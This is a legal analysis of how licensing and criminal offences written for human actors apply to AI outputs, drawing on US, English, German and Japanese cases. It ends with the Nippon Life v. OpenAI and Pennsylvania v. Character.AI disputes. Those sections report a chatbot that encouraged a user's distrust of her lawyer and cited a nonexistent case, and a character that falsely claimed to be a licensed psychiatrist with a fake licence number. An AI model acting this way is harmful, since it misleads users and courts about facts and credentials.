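# Criminal and professional offences that assume a human actor, and how they apply to AI outputs

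## What must someone be and do to commit these offences?

Many offences depend on who the actor is. People may not practise law or treat patients without the relevant licence, and private citizens may not pose as police officers. Legislatures wrote most of these rules assuming that a human would be acting, often with some intent. AI systems now produce the same words and carry out some of the same acts. Chatbots answer questions about evictions and symptoms, synthetic voices place telephone calls, and software drives cars. When an AI system's output (anything it says, writes or does) would have been an offence if a human had produced it, it can be unclear who has committed the offence, or whether anyone has.

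Any such output involves three parties. The developer is the company that builds and trains the AI system. The operator is the business that runs it or offers it to the public, and is often the same company. The user is the person who prompts or instructs it. Whether any of them has committed an offence depends on the ordinary elements of criminal liability. In the United States, these come mostly from state law, because the states license the professions and write most criminal statutes.

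### The act and the state of mind

An offence usually has two parts. The conduct element (actus reus) is the act, omission or state of affairs that the offence forbids. The mental element (mens rea) is the state of mind that must go with it. American lawyers tend to describe both in the terms of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a template for states to adopt or adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on mental states. Pennsylvania's version, *General requirements of culpability* (Pennsylvania General Assembly), follows the template closely but uses "intentionally" in place of "purposely".

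UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* defines an "act" as a bodily movement. Under the Code, nobody is guilty without either a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically capable of doing. A failure to act is enough on its own only if the offence expressly covers omissions or some other law imposes a duty to act. Software has no body, and neither does a company, which acts through its staff. Applying the rule to AI outputs therefore means looking at what people at the developer or operator did earlier, such as releasing the system. If the only complaint is that nobody stopped an output, a prosecutor has little basis for a charge unless some law required someone to stop it.

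Section 2.02 of the Code sets out four states of mind, from most to least blameworthy. A bookkeeper whose letterhead leads clients to believe that she is a lawyer acts purposely if she consciously aims to produce that belief. She acts knowingly if she only wants to look impressive but is aware that clients are practically certain to form the belief. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that they will form it, and negligently if she should be aware of that risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Proof of a more blameworthy state always satisfies a requirement for a less blameworthy one.

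Some of the Code's smaller rules matter a good deal for AI. If a statute specifies no state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes it does not. A defendant normally need not know that the conduct is an offence, so a mistake about what a licensing law covers is rarely a defence.

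### Offences with no mental element

Strict liability requires no proof of any state of mind for at least one element of the offence. The Code calls this "absolute liability" and allows it for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears". Licensing offences are often in those other statutes, among the provisions on the bar or the medical profession. If the statute does not mention a state of mind, courts have to decide whether the legislature meant to require one.

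In *State of Washington v. Naziyr Yishmael* (2020), the Washington Supreme Court held that the unlawful practice of law, as charged, was a strict liability offence. Yishmael, who was not a lawyer, charged clients $7,000 to $8,000 for advice that they could move into apparently abandoned houses, change the locks, file papers with the county recorder and in time acquire title. Police arrested some of the clients, and some lost almost everything they owned. Yishmael testified that he had never held himself out as a lawyer and did not believe he was practising law. The jury acquitted him of theft but convicted him of unlawful practice, after instructions that did not require it to find that he knew he was practising law. Justice Gonzalez, writing for the majority, upheld the conviction.

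The majority began with the text. Three of the statute's five clauses mention knowledge, but the clause on practising law does not. The majority then weighed eight factors. The strongest factor in favour of strict liability was that the crime is a "public welfare offense", which puts the burden of care on whoever is best placed to avoid a harm. The modest penalty for a first violation and the ease of looking up what counts as legal practice also favoured it. The small number of expected prosecutions weighed against it, as did the chance that a defendant could face several felony counts at once. Justice Wiggins dissented and would have required proof of knowledge. He warned that the majority's reading may make it a crime to give someone basic legal advice for free.

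The public-welfare reasoning applies fairly easily to AI, since an operator is at least as well placed as a lone adviser to prevent unlicensed advice. But other states need not follow it. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2022), if a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, courts must read it as requiring knowledge unless it clearly indicates strict liability. This rule also applies to offences outside the criminal code.

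### Who counts as a person

Offences typically open with "a person who" or "whoever", and in American law those words seldom mean only human beings. The first section of the United States Code provides that, in Acts of Congress, both words include corporations, companies, associations, firms and partnerships unless the context indicates otherwise. The Model Penal Code likewise extends "person", "he" and "actor" to corporations "where relevant". When an offence seems to lack an actor because a machine produced the output, the company that runs the machine may therefore qualify as one.

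Washington's courts have treated a company as an unlicensed practitioner of law. A savings and loan association charged people buying and selling houses for selecting and filling in deeds, promissory notes and similar forms. In *Bar Ass'n v. Great Western Federal*, Justice Stafford (1978) held for the court that this was unauthorised practice. He wrote that "the nature and character of the service performed" determines whether an activity is legal practice, and that whether the performer has authority to do it is a separate inquiry. A Washington provision, quoted in an opinion from the Washington Courts, bars any person from practising unless "he or she" is an active member of the bar, but such wording did not prevent the ruling against the company.

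Several legislatures have ruled out treating an AI system itself as a legal person. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, enacted in 2023, defines "person" to include organisations and exclude artificial intelligence. Tennessee adopted a similar exclusion in April 2026 for algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Idaho and Utah instead forbid granting personhood to AI, animals or nature, while corporations keep theirs (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (Tony Rost, The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills, and reports that legislators mainly want to stop companies from shifting liability onto their software.

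Under these statutes, software cannot be the offender. Florida's attorney general has remarked that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Whether anyone else is guilty still depends on the conduct and state of mind of the people and companies involved.

### Doing the work and claiming the title

Professional offences come in two kinds. One forbids doing reserved work, the tasks that only licence holders may perform. The other forbids holding out, which is presenting oneself, or letting oneself be presented, as a licensed professional. The Revised Code of Washington puts both in a single clause, under which a nonlawyer may neither practise law nor hold "himself or herself out as entitled to practice law". A person can do one without the other. Yishmael never claimed to be a lawyer, but that was no defence. The savings and loan association had sellers acknowledge in its standard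 letter that it was not acting as their attorney, and that was no defence either. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's disclaimer that it is not a lawyer may be a defence to a charge of holding out, but it is not a defence to a charge of doing reserved work.

England and Wales separate the two offences and give them different mental elements. Section 14 of the Legal Services Act 2007, *Offence to carry on a reserved legal activity if not entitled*, requires no proof of intent. The accused has a defence only if they show that they did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that they were committing the offence. This is in effect a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the defendant. Section 17 of the *Legal Services Act 2007*, which covers holding out, requires either a wilful pretence or an intention to imply something false. The reserved work is also much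 narrower than in Washington. Russell-Cooke's *What's reserved* lists the six reserved activities, which include appearing in court, conducting litigation and probate work, but not general legal advice.

The Texas Penal Code's *Falsely Holding Oneself Out as a Lawyer* (2021) makes it a felony to pose as a lawyer "with intent to obtain an economic benefit". The Code's *Unauthorized Practice of Law* requires the same intent, and its opening clauses concern claims for personal injury and property damage.

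### Prosecution and civil enforcement

Criminal prosecution is the least common way of enforcing these rules. In Washington, a first violation carries up to 364 days in jail and later ones are felonies. But prosecutions are so rare that the state had no pattern jury instruction for the crime when Yishmael's case reached its highest court. More often, a bar association, prosecutor or attorney general asks a civil court for an injunction (an order to stop). In medicine and other professions, a licensing board can usually issue a similar order itself.

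Civil enforcement is easier than criminal prosecution in almost every respect. A Washington prosecutor who seeks an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation must show only that the case is more likely than not true (a preponderance of the evidence), while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the savings and loan case, the bar association won its injunction without showing that the practice had harmed anyone. To stop unlicensed practice, an enforcer generally does not have to prove intent either, even in a state where the matching crime requires it.

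*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) separates "unlawful" machine behaviour, which breaches a binding rule, from the smaller class of "criminal" behaviour. An AI output can put an operator in breach of licensing law without making anyone a criminal. Civil enforcement removes only the problem of intent, because an injunction still needs a defendant who has done what the law forbids.

### What can go missing

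A gap exists when an output would have been an offence had a human produced it, and yet nobody has committed the offence. That can come about through any of three absences, alone or together:

- No legal person performed the act. A legal person is a human being, company or other body that can hold duties and face a lawsuit or prosecution. An AI system is not one, so if nothing the developer, operator or user did amounts to the forbidden conduct, the conduct belongs to nobody.
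- No one had the required state of mind. A company may have released the system and profited from it without anyone there intending, knowing of or consciously risking the output in question.
- The statute's verb fits only humans. A court may decide that "practise", "pretend", "call" or "drive" describes something that only a human being can do, whatever the definition of "person".

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses Abbott and Sarch's term "hard AI crime" for cases in which a system learned harmful behaviour that no programmer or owner asked for. If an owner did intend the crime, the law can treat the program as a tool, much as the doctrine of innocent agency treats a person who unwittingly carries out someone else's crime. This approach is not available for hard AI crimes. Ashton points out that accessory liability is not available either, because a helper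 is guilty only if the one they helped committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one.

### One tenant, three helpers

Suppose a tenant in Washington is sued for eviction and must answer within days. A friend with no law licence, a form-filling program and a general-purpose chatbot each give her the same advice on which court form to file and the same form completed with her details.

Washington Courts' *GR 24 Definition of the Practice of Law* defines the practice as applying legal principles and judgment to another person's circumstances when this requires the knowledge and skill of someone with legal training. Its examples include giving advice "for fees or other consideration" and selecting, drafting or completing documents that affect legal rights, for which it mentions no fee. The tenant runs no risk, since people may act for themselves.

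The friend satisfies every element. She is a person, she is not a member of the bar, and she selected and completed a legal document for someone else. The offence is strict, so her good intentions are irrelevant. Charging nothing does not clearly exempt her, since vLex's *State Admission to Practice*, a treatise on Washington practice, advises that declining payment is not by itself enough to avoid unauthorised practice. The court rule does allow unpaid help with court forms for protection from harassment or domestic violence, but that exception does not cover an eviction form. A prosecution would still be very unlikely. A companion chapter, vLex's *Unauthorized Practice of Law*, asks how courts can use such a broad definition without criminalising much of what nonlawyers do every day.

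For the form-filling program, the legal person can be the company that sells it. Its staff decided which answers lead to which form, and that is human conduct even though it took place months before the tenant typed anything. The company's best defence is that the court rule permits the sale of legal forms "in any format". However, the Washington State Bar Association acknowledges in *Regulation of Online Legal Services* (2024) that software which guides consumers through court forms could violate the current definition. The company could also rely on an older case about mortgage lenders. The Washington Supreme Court thought it beyond serious dispute that a lender practised law when it selected and completed loan documents, but allowed the lender to do so. According to the dissent in *Perkins v. CTX Mortgage Co*, the majority allowed this because the lay employees exercised no legal discretion.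 A program that copies answers into templates drafted by lawyers seems similar to those employees, but the lender was preparing documents for its own loans and a software seller is not.

The chatbot is a harder case because nobody at the operator chose this form for this tenant or wrote a rule that did. The chatbot itself cannot commit the offence, since Washington defines a "nonlawyer" as a person. The operator is a person, and its ignorance of the conversation does not matter under a strict offence. It is unclear, though, whether a company practises law by running a service whose outputs do legal work. Under the 1978 test, which looks to the character of the service, the bar has the stronger argument. The operator can reply that its staff, unlike the savings and loan association's employee, applied no legal judgment to anyone's circumstances. If a court accepts that reply, no legal person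 has performed the act that the offence requires.

Under a rule that requires knowledge, as Justice Wiggins proposed, the results vary more. The friend might be acquitted if she honestly believed that unauthorised practice meant appearing in court, which was roughly Yishmael's own account. The seller of the form-filling program knows what the program does, because its staff designed it to do that. The chatbot's operator knows nothing about this tenant, so a prosecutor would have to argue that awareness of a high probability is enough, and might prove that awareness with records showing that many tenants had received completed eviction forms. The operator's conduct would still be in doubt too, so the prosecutor would have to prove two contested elements, instead of one under the strict rule.

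The difference between the helpers is wider for an offence of false pretence, which in English law requires wilful pretence or an intention to mislead. If each helper's answer included the words "I am a lawyer", the friend would have lied and would be guilty. An employee would have written the program's words, so a prosecutor could ask what that employee meant. But the chatbot might have generated the words without anyone at the operator having written, requested or foreseen them, and then no human would have intended the claim.

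## Who practises law when software gives the legal advice?

The Washington tenant is hypothetical, but American courts have faced similar cases since the 1990s, when companies were selling software that prepares wills, contracts and bankruptcy papers. The software had no licence and could not be the defendant, so judges had to decide whether the company behind it had practised law and, if so, which of the company's acts counted as practice. An insurer has now asked a federal judge in Chicago to decide the same question about ChatGPT.

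### Quicken Family Lawyer

Parsons Technology, an Iowa company, published Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that supplied legal forms, agreements and wills with instructions for completing them, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. Law professor Arthur Miller guided users through the program on screen, Government Technology reported. Texas's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, made up of six lawyers and three lay people, sued to stop Parsons from selling the program in the state. Texas law defined legal practice to include giving advice and any service requiring "legal skill or knowledge", such as preparing a will.

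In January 1999 a federal trial judge, Barefoot Sanders, ruled for the committee and then banned two versions of the program. According to Casebriefs, he reasoned that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill and is therefore legal practice. Sanders treated the sale and distribution of the program as the offending act. Parsons had sold it, so the actor was easy to identify, and nobody had to ask what the software itself was doing on a customer's computer. In 1992 a Texas appeals court had similarly held that a nonlawyer's self-help manual on wills was unauthorised practice.

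Texas legislators were already considering a bill to reverse the result. In the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), supporters argued that the bans restricted speech and that no one had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials, while complaints against licensed lawyers were common. Opponents objected to "cyber lawyers", interactive videos that gave opinions on users' answers to questions, and wanted them to meet the same licensing requirements as live lawyers. They also pointed out that the buyer of a bad program cannot complain to the State Bar, as the client of an incompetent lawyer can.

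The supporters won, and the new law excluded the design, publication and sale of software from the practice of law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The law took effect immediately. In June 1999, in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999), the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban and set aside the judgment because the law had changed. It did not consider whether Sanders had read the old law correctly.

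A disclaimer did not help the savings and loan association in Washington, because that state's test depends on the work done. The Texas legislature, however, exempted software that carries a disclaimer. The exemption covers more than form-filling programs, so a chatbot's operator could try to rely on it. The committee could answer that the operator does more than publish a product when its servers compose a new reply to each user's problem. The exemption changed only the civil definition of legal practice, not the separate, narrower definition that applies to the state's criminal offences.

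### A bankruptcy program for $219

In January 2002 Jayson Reynoso, a debtor in northern California, paid $219 for 60 days' access to the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. Henry Ihejirika, who was not a lawyer, owned and ran Frankfort Digital Services, the business behind the website. The site described the engine as an "expert system" that knew the law, and it offered a "Bankruptcy Vault" of supposed loopholes. Reynoso typed in his debts, income and property, and the software produced a complete set of court forms. It also chose his exemptions (the rules that let a bankrupt person keep certain property) and cited a section of California law that he had not entered.

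The software also put "Not Applicable" where a paid preparer should have signed, and added a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that Reynoso had prepared the papers himself with no other human involved. The trustee handling Reynoso's bankruptcy noticed errors in the petition and learned from him about the website. The United States Trustee, a separate Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, then took Frankfort to court.

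Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Fletcher (2007) rejected Frankfort's main defence in *In Re Jayson Reynoso*. Frankfort had argued that it only made and owned a program, which customers used to prepare their own documents. Federal law regulates any "person" who prepares bankruptcy documents for payment without being a lawyer or working for one, and the Bankruptcy Code counts corporations as persons. The software had reworded customers' answers and determined where they went, while the customers only supplied data and printed the result. Fletcher saw no material difference between this and earlier cases about human preparers, and found that the law did not require a preparer to meet its customers.

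That made Frankfort a preparer. Preparers may only type, so the court also had to decide whether Frankfort had practised law under California's rules. Fletcher relied on several features taken together. Frankfort had advertised legal expertise and promised a service comparable to that of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer". Its software had chosen the exemptions, the legal citations and the right schedule for each piece of information. Courts had treated making these choices as legal practice when humans did it. She wrote that, in that setting, the system offered "personalized — albeit automated — counsel". She did not ask whether anyone at Frankfort knew what advice Reynoso had received.

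The bankruptcy court had imposed heavy civil sanctions. It imposed fines for nine violations in every case that a Frankfort customer filed in the district, ordered the company to repay a year's fees, and barred it from preparing petitions there. Fletcher upheld the judgment.

In footnote 9, however, she expressed no view on whether "software alone, or other types of programs" would constitute the practice of law. The ruling relied on both kinds of professional offence, doing reserved work and holding out, and did not decide whether the work alone would have been enough. A chatbot that reads a user's letters and drafts a motion makes many more choices than Ziinet did. But the operator of a general-purpose chatbot may never have promised legal expertise, and may have told users to consult a lawyer. It would then have a good argument that *Reynoso* does not apply.

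### LegalZoom's employees

Fortune's *Can Software Practice Law* (2011) predicted that a pending Missouri case would produce only the second court ruling on self-help legal software, after *Parsons*. That count leaves out *Reynoso*. The defendant was LegalZoom, a website that sold legal documents. Todd Janson had paid it $121.95 for a will, and two other customers had paid $249 for papers to set up a company. They sued on behalf of everyone in Missouri who had bought documents from the site since late 2004. They argued only that LegalZoom had no right to prepare legal documents for a fee. They did not claim that the documents were flawed, and none of them had believed that they were receiving legal advice.

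LegalZoom's customers answered an online questionnaire that skipped irrelevant questions, such as those about children for customers who had none. An employee checked the answers for spelling, completeness and consistency. Software then put the answers into a template written by lawyers from outside Missouri and deleted the parts that did not apply. After a formatting check, an employee printed and posted the document. Staff had strict instructions not to give legal advice.

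In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, Judge Laughrey compared LegalZoom's business with those in earlier Missouri cases. The state's supreme court had allowed a company to sell do-it-yourself divorce kits, made up of blank forms and general instructions, because the buyer did the work. But the court had stopped several businesses from charging to prepare documents for other people. LegalZoom claimed to be selling the equivalent of the kit, yet it advertised that "LegalZoom takes over" once the customer had answered a few questions. Laughrey concluded that it was selling a service as well as a product.

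She gave two explanations of how LegalZoom might have practised law. The first was that the service went beyond self-help "because of the role played by its human employees", who reviewed and corrected the documents. This is a weak basis, since checking spelling and page breaks takes no legal judgment. Florida's supreme court, however, had counted correcting a customer's errors as legal assistance. The second was that an employee had used Missouri law to write the branching program, and "that human input" created the document. She reasoned that a computer in California could not prepare a legal document unless a human had programmed it with legal principles. She saw little or no difference between LegalZoom and a lawyer who asks a client questions and drafts a document from the answers.

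Laughrey let most of the case go to trial but dismissed the claims about patent and trademark applications, which LegalZoom had argued were a federal matter. According to *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the order left LegalZoom's role in the transaction as a question of fact. The parties settled before a jury could decide it.

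The penalty clause of Missouri's statute names corporations, so "person" clearly included them. Proving the conduct would be harder for a modern plaintiff. No employee proofreads a chatbot's answers before the user sees them, so Laughrey's first explanation does not apply. Her second requires someone to have chosen the legal rules in advance, but a chatbot can draft a Missouri will without anyone at its developer having written a rule about Missouri wills, because it can learn how wills read from its training text. A plaintiff would have to argue that choosing the training data and deciding to let the system answer legal questions are the same kind of human input. That argument is plausible, but it stretches Laughrey's point that a person had selected the law that went into the customer's document.

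### If a machine can do it, is it law?

The remark that seems most helpful to AI companies comes from a dispute over overtime pay. David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, spent 15 months in North Carolina reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom. He earned $25 an hour and often worked 45 to 55 hours a week, with no higher rate for overtime. Federal law denies overtime pay to licensed lawyers who are practising law, but Lola said that he was not practising law. Following the firm's instructions, he looked for search terms, sorted documents into categories and sometimes blacked out passages. Software had marked most of the documents before he saw them.

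The trial judge dismissed the claim, relying on a North Carolina ethics opinion that listed document review among legal support services. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, revived the claim. Judge Rosemary Pooler accepted Lola's account as true, as a court must at that stage, and found that he had described work involving no legal judgment. Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work* quotes her as noting that the parties agreed that someone who does tasks a machine could perform entirely "cannot be said to engage in the practice of law".

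Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018), in *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, read this as a turning point and predict that fewer tasks will count as the practice of law as machines improve. Taken to its end, the argument implies that a machine could never practise law, because any legal task it could do without help would no longer count as legal practice. If a chatbot can draft a motion by itself, for example, then drafting the motion is not legal practice and the chatbot's operator has broken no rule.

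This argument works only if Pooler's sentence states a general rule of law, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. The parties had agreed on the point at oral argument, so she did not have to decide it. The case was about whether an employee used enough judgment to lose his right to overtime, not who may advise the public. Law and the Workplace's *Second Circuit Revives Contract Attorneys Misclassification Suit* (2015) describes a narrower holding, that Lola had adequately claimed that document review may not necessarily be legal practice in North Carolina.

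The rule would also exclude too much from legal practice. It covers what an individual does, so once software could draft motions, a nonlawyer could charge strangers for drafting them, and a licensed lawyer who drafted them all day could demand overtime. The rule also conflicts with *Reynoso*, where Ziinet chose a debtor's exemptions with no human help and the Ninth Circuit still called the result legal practice. Neither appeals court binds the other, and they were applying the laws of different states. But the two decisions are consistent if "machine" in *Lola* was shorthand for work that needs no legal judgment. Choosing which exemptions a debtor should claim requires that judgment, whether a person or software makes the choice, while searching for a list of words does not.

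### Contract software in Germany and Japan

Germany's highest civil court considered Smartlaw, a program much like LegalZoom's, and reached a different result. Smartlaw asked customers questions and assembled contracts from their answers. Its operator, the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, had no licence to practise law. The Hamburg bar sued the company, arguing that only lawyers could lawfully offer such a service (Solmecke, 2022). German law defines a legal service as any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case (*Ist ein digitaler Vertragsdokumentengenerator zulässig*, 2021).

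The Federal Court of Justice ruled for the publisher in September 2021. According to the Hamburg bar's statement that day, *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, 2021), the court found that the publisher was not acting in anyone's specific affairs. The publisher had written standard clauses in advance for typical situations, and the program did not account for a customer's unusual circumstances. Customers therefore did not expect anyone to examine their own case.

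Ziinet and LegalZoom also sorted people into standard situations, so differences in technology do not explain the different outcomes. The German court asked whether the program examined an individual's legal position. Fletcher and Laughrey were more concerned with how much of the work the customer had handed over. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* notes that the judgment dealt specifically with a pre-programmed contract generator. A chatbot that reads a letter from a user's landlord and comments on it comes much closer to examining an individual case. Its operator also could not easily argue that the machine alone had acted. According to the account of the judgment in Betriebs-Berater (2021), the activity under examination was the publisher's own, carried out through the program.

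Japan's rule depends more on whether there is a dispute. Article 72 of the Attorneys Act forbids nonlawyers to handle legal matters for reward as a business, and violators face up to two years in prison. In 2022 the Ministry of Justice told companies that AI contract review might breach the article, which alarmed the industry. In August 2023 the ministry issued guidance that divides the offence into three requirements, and a service breaks the law only if it meets all three.

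The first requirement is reward. A free service usually falls outside the ban unless it is a way of bringing in payment for something else. The second is a "legal case", meaning an actual dispute over legal rights or something comparable. Ordinary contract negotiations between companies generally do not qualify, but drafting a settlement of an existing dispute may. The third is legal work such as an expert opinion. Software that compares a contract with a template and shows general explanations does not meet this requirement, but software that assesses the legal risks of a particular deal may. Even a service that meets all three requirements is lawful if its user is a lawyer who checks and corrects the output.

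The guidance does not bind Japanese courts, but it gives contract-software companies more certainty than *Reynoso* or *Janson* does. It gives much less reassurance to the operator of a chatbot that drafts court papers for the public, because litigation is plainly a dispute and no lawyer checks the result.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

That is roughly what happened in the Chicago case, if the insurer's allegations are correct. Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA and had disability cover through her employer's policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer began paying her in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to end the lawsuit permanently.

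A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her it was impossible. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed on 4 March, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, filed a motion to reopen the case, arguing among other things that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The court refused in February 2025, saying that a change of mind was not a reason to reopen a lawsuit.

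Nippon Life counts 21 further motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the first case. Dela Torre also started a second lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon Life to it in March 2025. The insurer counts 44 motions, memoranda and similar requests in that case, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. It alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped to write them all. Its evidence includes matching phrasing, formatting and icons, and a citation to a court decision that does not exist. When asked about that decision, ChatGPT described the case and gave the same volume and page number.

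Nippon Life sued OpenAI in this action, not Dela Torre. It alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, aided an abuse of the court process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reported that OpenAI told the court "ChatGPT is not a person" and neither has nor uses any legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. It said that any bad arguments she made were a matter for the judge in her own cases. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI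 Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI's position is that Nippon Life should be pursuing the people who misuse ChatGPT.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it sounds. ChatGPT is not a person, but the defendant is OpenAI, which is a company. Nippon Life invited the confusion by stating, in the part of its complaint on unlicensed practice, that ChatGPT engaged in the practice of law and concluding that OpenAI is therefore guilty. That conclusion requires an attribution rule, which treats one actor's conduct or knowledge as another's, such as an employee's as the employer's. Nippon Life identified no such rule for software in the complaint. It later argued that product liability law makes OpenAI responsible for its tool, but that law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods without treating them as having done whatever the product did.

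The insurer could avoid the problem by arguing that OpenAI, like Frankfort, provided the service itself. According to its complaint, each question goes to OpenAI's servers, which generate the answer and send it back, and OpenAI sets the rules for what ChatGPT may discuss. Nippon Life says those rules did not prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice or drafting until 29 October 2025. On these facts, ChatGPT looks more like LegalZoom's service than the Missouri divorce kit, which the buyer took home. OpenAI's best reply is that Dela Torre directed the work throughout, and that OpenAI never offered to handle a legal problem for her.

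OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT uses no legal skill raises the separate question of whether legal practice depends on what goes on inside whoever or whatever does the work. The Illinois definition that Nippon Life quotes covers preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters, and does not mention the worker's understanding. It comes from a 1933 case against an organisation, the Association of Real Estate Taxpayers of Illinois. But it refers to clients, and OpenAI can deny that an ordinary ChatGPT user is one. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, objects that OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT as an aid to people without lawyers while describing it as a mere predictor of words. The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT can know or intend anything, but that matters mainly to the other two claims, because the licensing provision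 that Nippon Life quotes mentions no state of mind.

Dela Torre's right to represent herself does not settle the matter either, because it protects her but not someone who helps her. Kalish thinks a friend who had given her the same help would clearly have broken the law, much like the Washington tenant's friend.

Kalish also points out that Nippon Life sued under the less obvious of two Illinois statutes, the Attorney Act. This act dates from the mid-1800s and provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence. Legislators had unlicensed individuals in mind. In an 1841 case about a document that an unlicensed agent had signed, the Illinois Supreme Court said the licensing requirement protected clients from the ignorance of "pretenders". Later in the century, legal work spread from the courtroom into business transactions, and lawyers had to compete with corporations. In 1917 Illinois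 passed the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Nippon Life did not mention this act in its complaint.

Given the 1917 Act, OpenAI could hardly argue that the law does not cover companies, but Nippon Life would still have to show that OpenAI provided legal services by running ChatGPT. Nippon Life also faces a difficulty that the United States Trustee in *Reynoso* and the customers in *Janson* did not, because it is the opponent of the person who received the advice. A licensing law meant to protect clients from bad advisers may not entitle their opponents to compensation, and the passage Nippon Life quotes from the Attorney Act mentions contempt of court, not damages. An injunction may therefore be easier to win than the $10 million.

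The case was still pending in October 2026. The effect of a dismissal would depend on its grounds. If the judge holds that an opponent cannot sue for unlicensed practice, a bar association or the state's attorney general could still bring the same claim. If the judge rules that the Attorney Act does not apply to companies, future plaintiffs would have to rely on the 1917 Act. Only a ruling that running a chatbot is not the practice of law would protect OpenAI from both statutes, and that protection would apply only in Illinois and only until the state's own supreme court took up the question.

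## Who breaks the law when a chatbot claims to be a doctor or therapist?

Nippon Life's complaint is about legal work that ChatGPT allegedly did, while a Pennsylvania case is mainly about holding out. The state's medical licensing authority, the State Board of Medicine, sued Character Technologies in the Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. The company runs Character.AI, where people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. According to the Board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the service has over 20 million monthly users and over 18 million characters.

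Since February, a state task force of 12 officials had been searching for any chatbot that misleads people into thinking it holds a professional licence. By May, the state had also received 18 complaints through a new reporting system, according to White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched Character.AI for "psychiatry". He picked a character called Emilie from a long list of results. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

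The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The replies mentioned depression and the option of booking an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, and the reply was that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Other replies described a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in Britain. When he asked about a Pennsylvania licence, the reply was yes, with a remark about having worked in Philadelphia for a time and a licence number, PS306189, which is not a valid number for a Pennsylvania doctor.

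The board is asking the court to order the company to "cease and desist" from practising medicine unlawfully, according to Health Law Advisor, which quotes the request. It has not accused anyone of a crime or asked for damages. The Shapiro Administration, the state governor's office, announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

### Which words of the Medical Practice Act fit?

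Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful for "any person to practice, or attempt to offer to practice" medicine without a licence. A separate provision lists four things that only a medical doctor may do. The law firm Cooley (2026) summarises these as practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title to hold forth as authorised to practise, and holding forth as authorised in any other way. "Holding forth" is the Act's term for holding out.

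The board can apply "any person" to Character Technologies, which has no medical licence, with little difficulty. The company is a corporation, and Pennsylvania's general rules for interpreting statutes include corporations in the word "person".

The term "practice" fits less well. The Act defines medicine as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, which is too broad to help much in classifying a single conversation. The replies that the board quotes raised the possibility of depression and proposed an assessment, but they did not include a diagnosis, a prescription or a treatment plan. A human who had written only these replies would have offered care without providing it.

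That makes "attempt to offer to practice" more promising, since the replies did offer an assessment. But "attempt" usually implies that someone is trying to do something, and nobody at Character Technologies was trying to offer this man psychiatric care. The board could respond that a law against attempted offers must also cover an offer that a patient actually receives, even if nobody was trying to make one.

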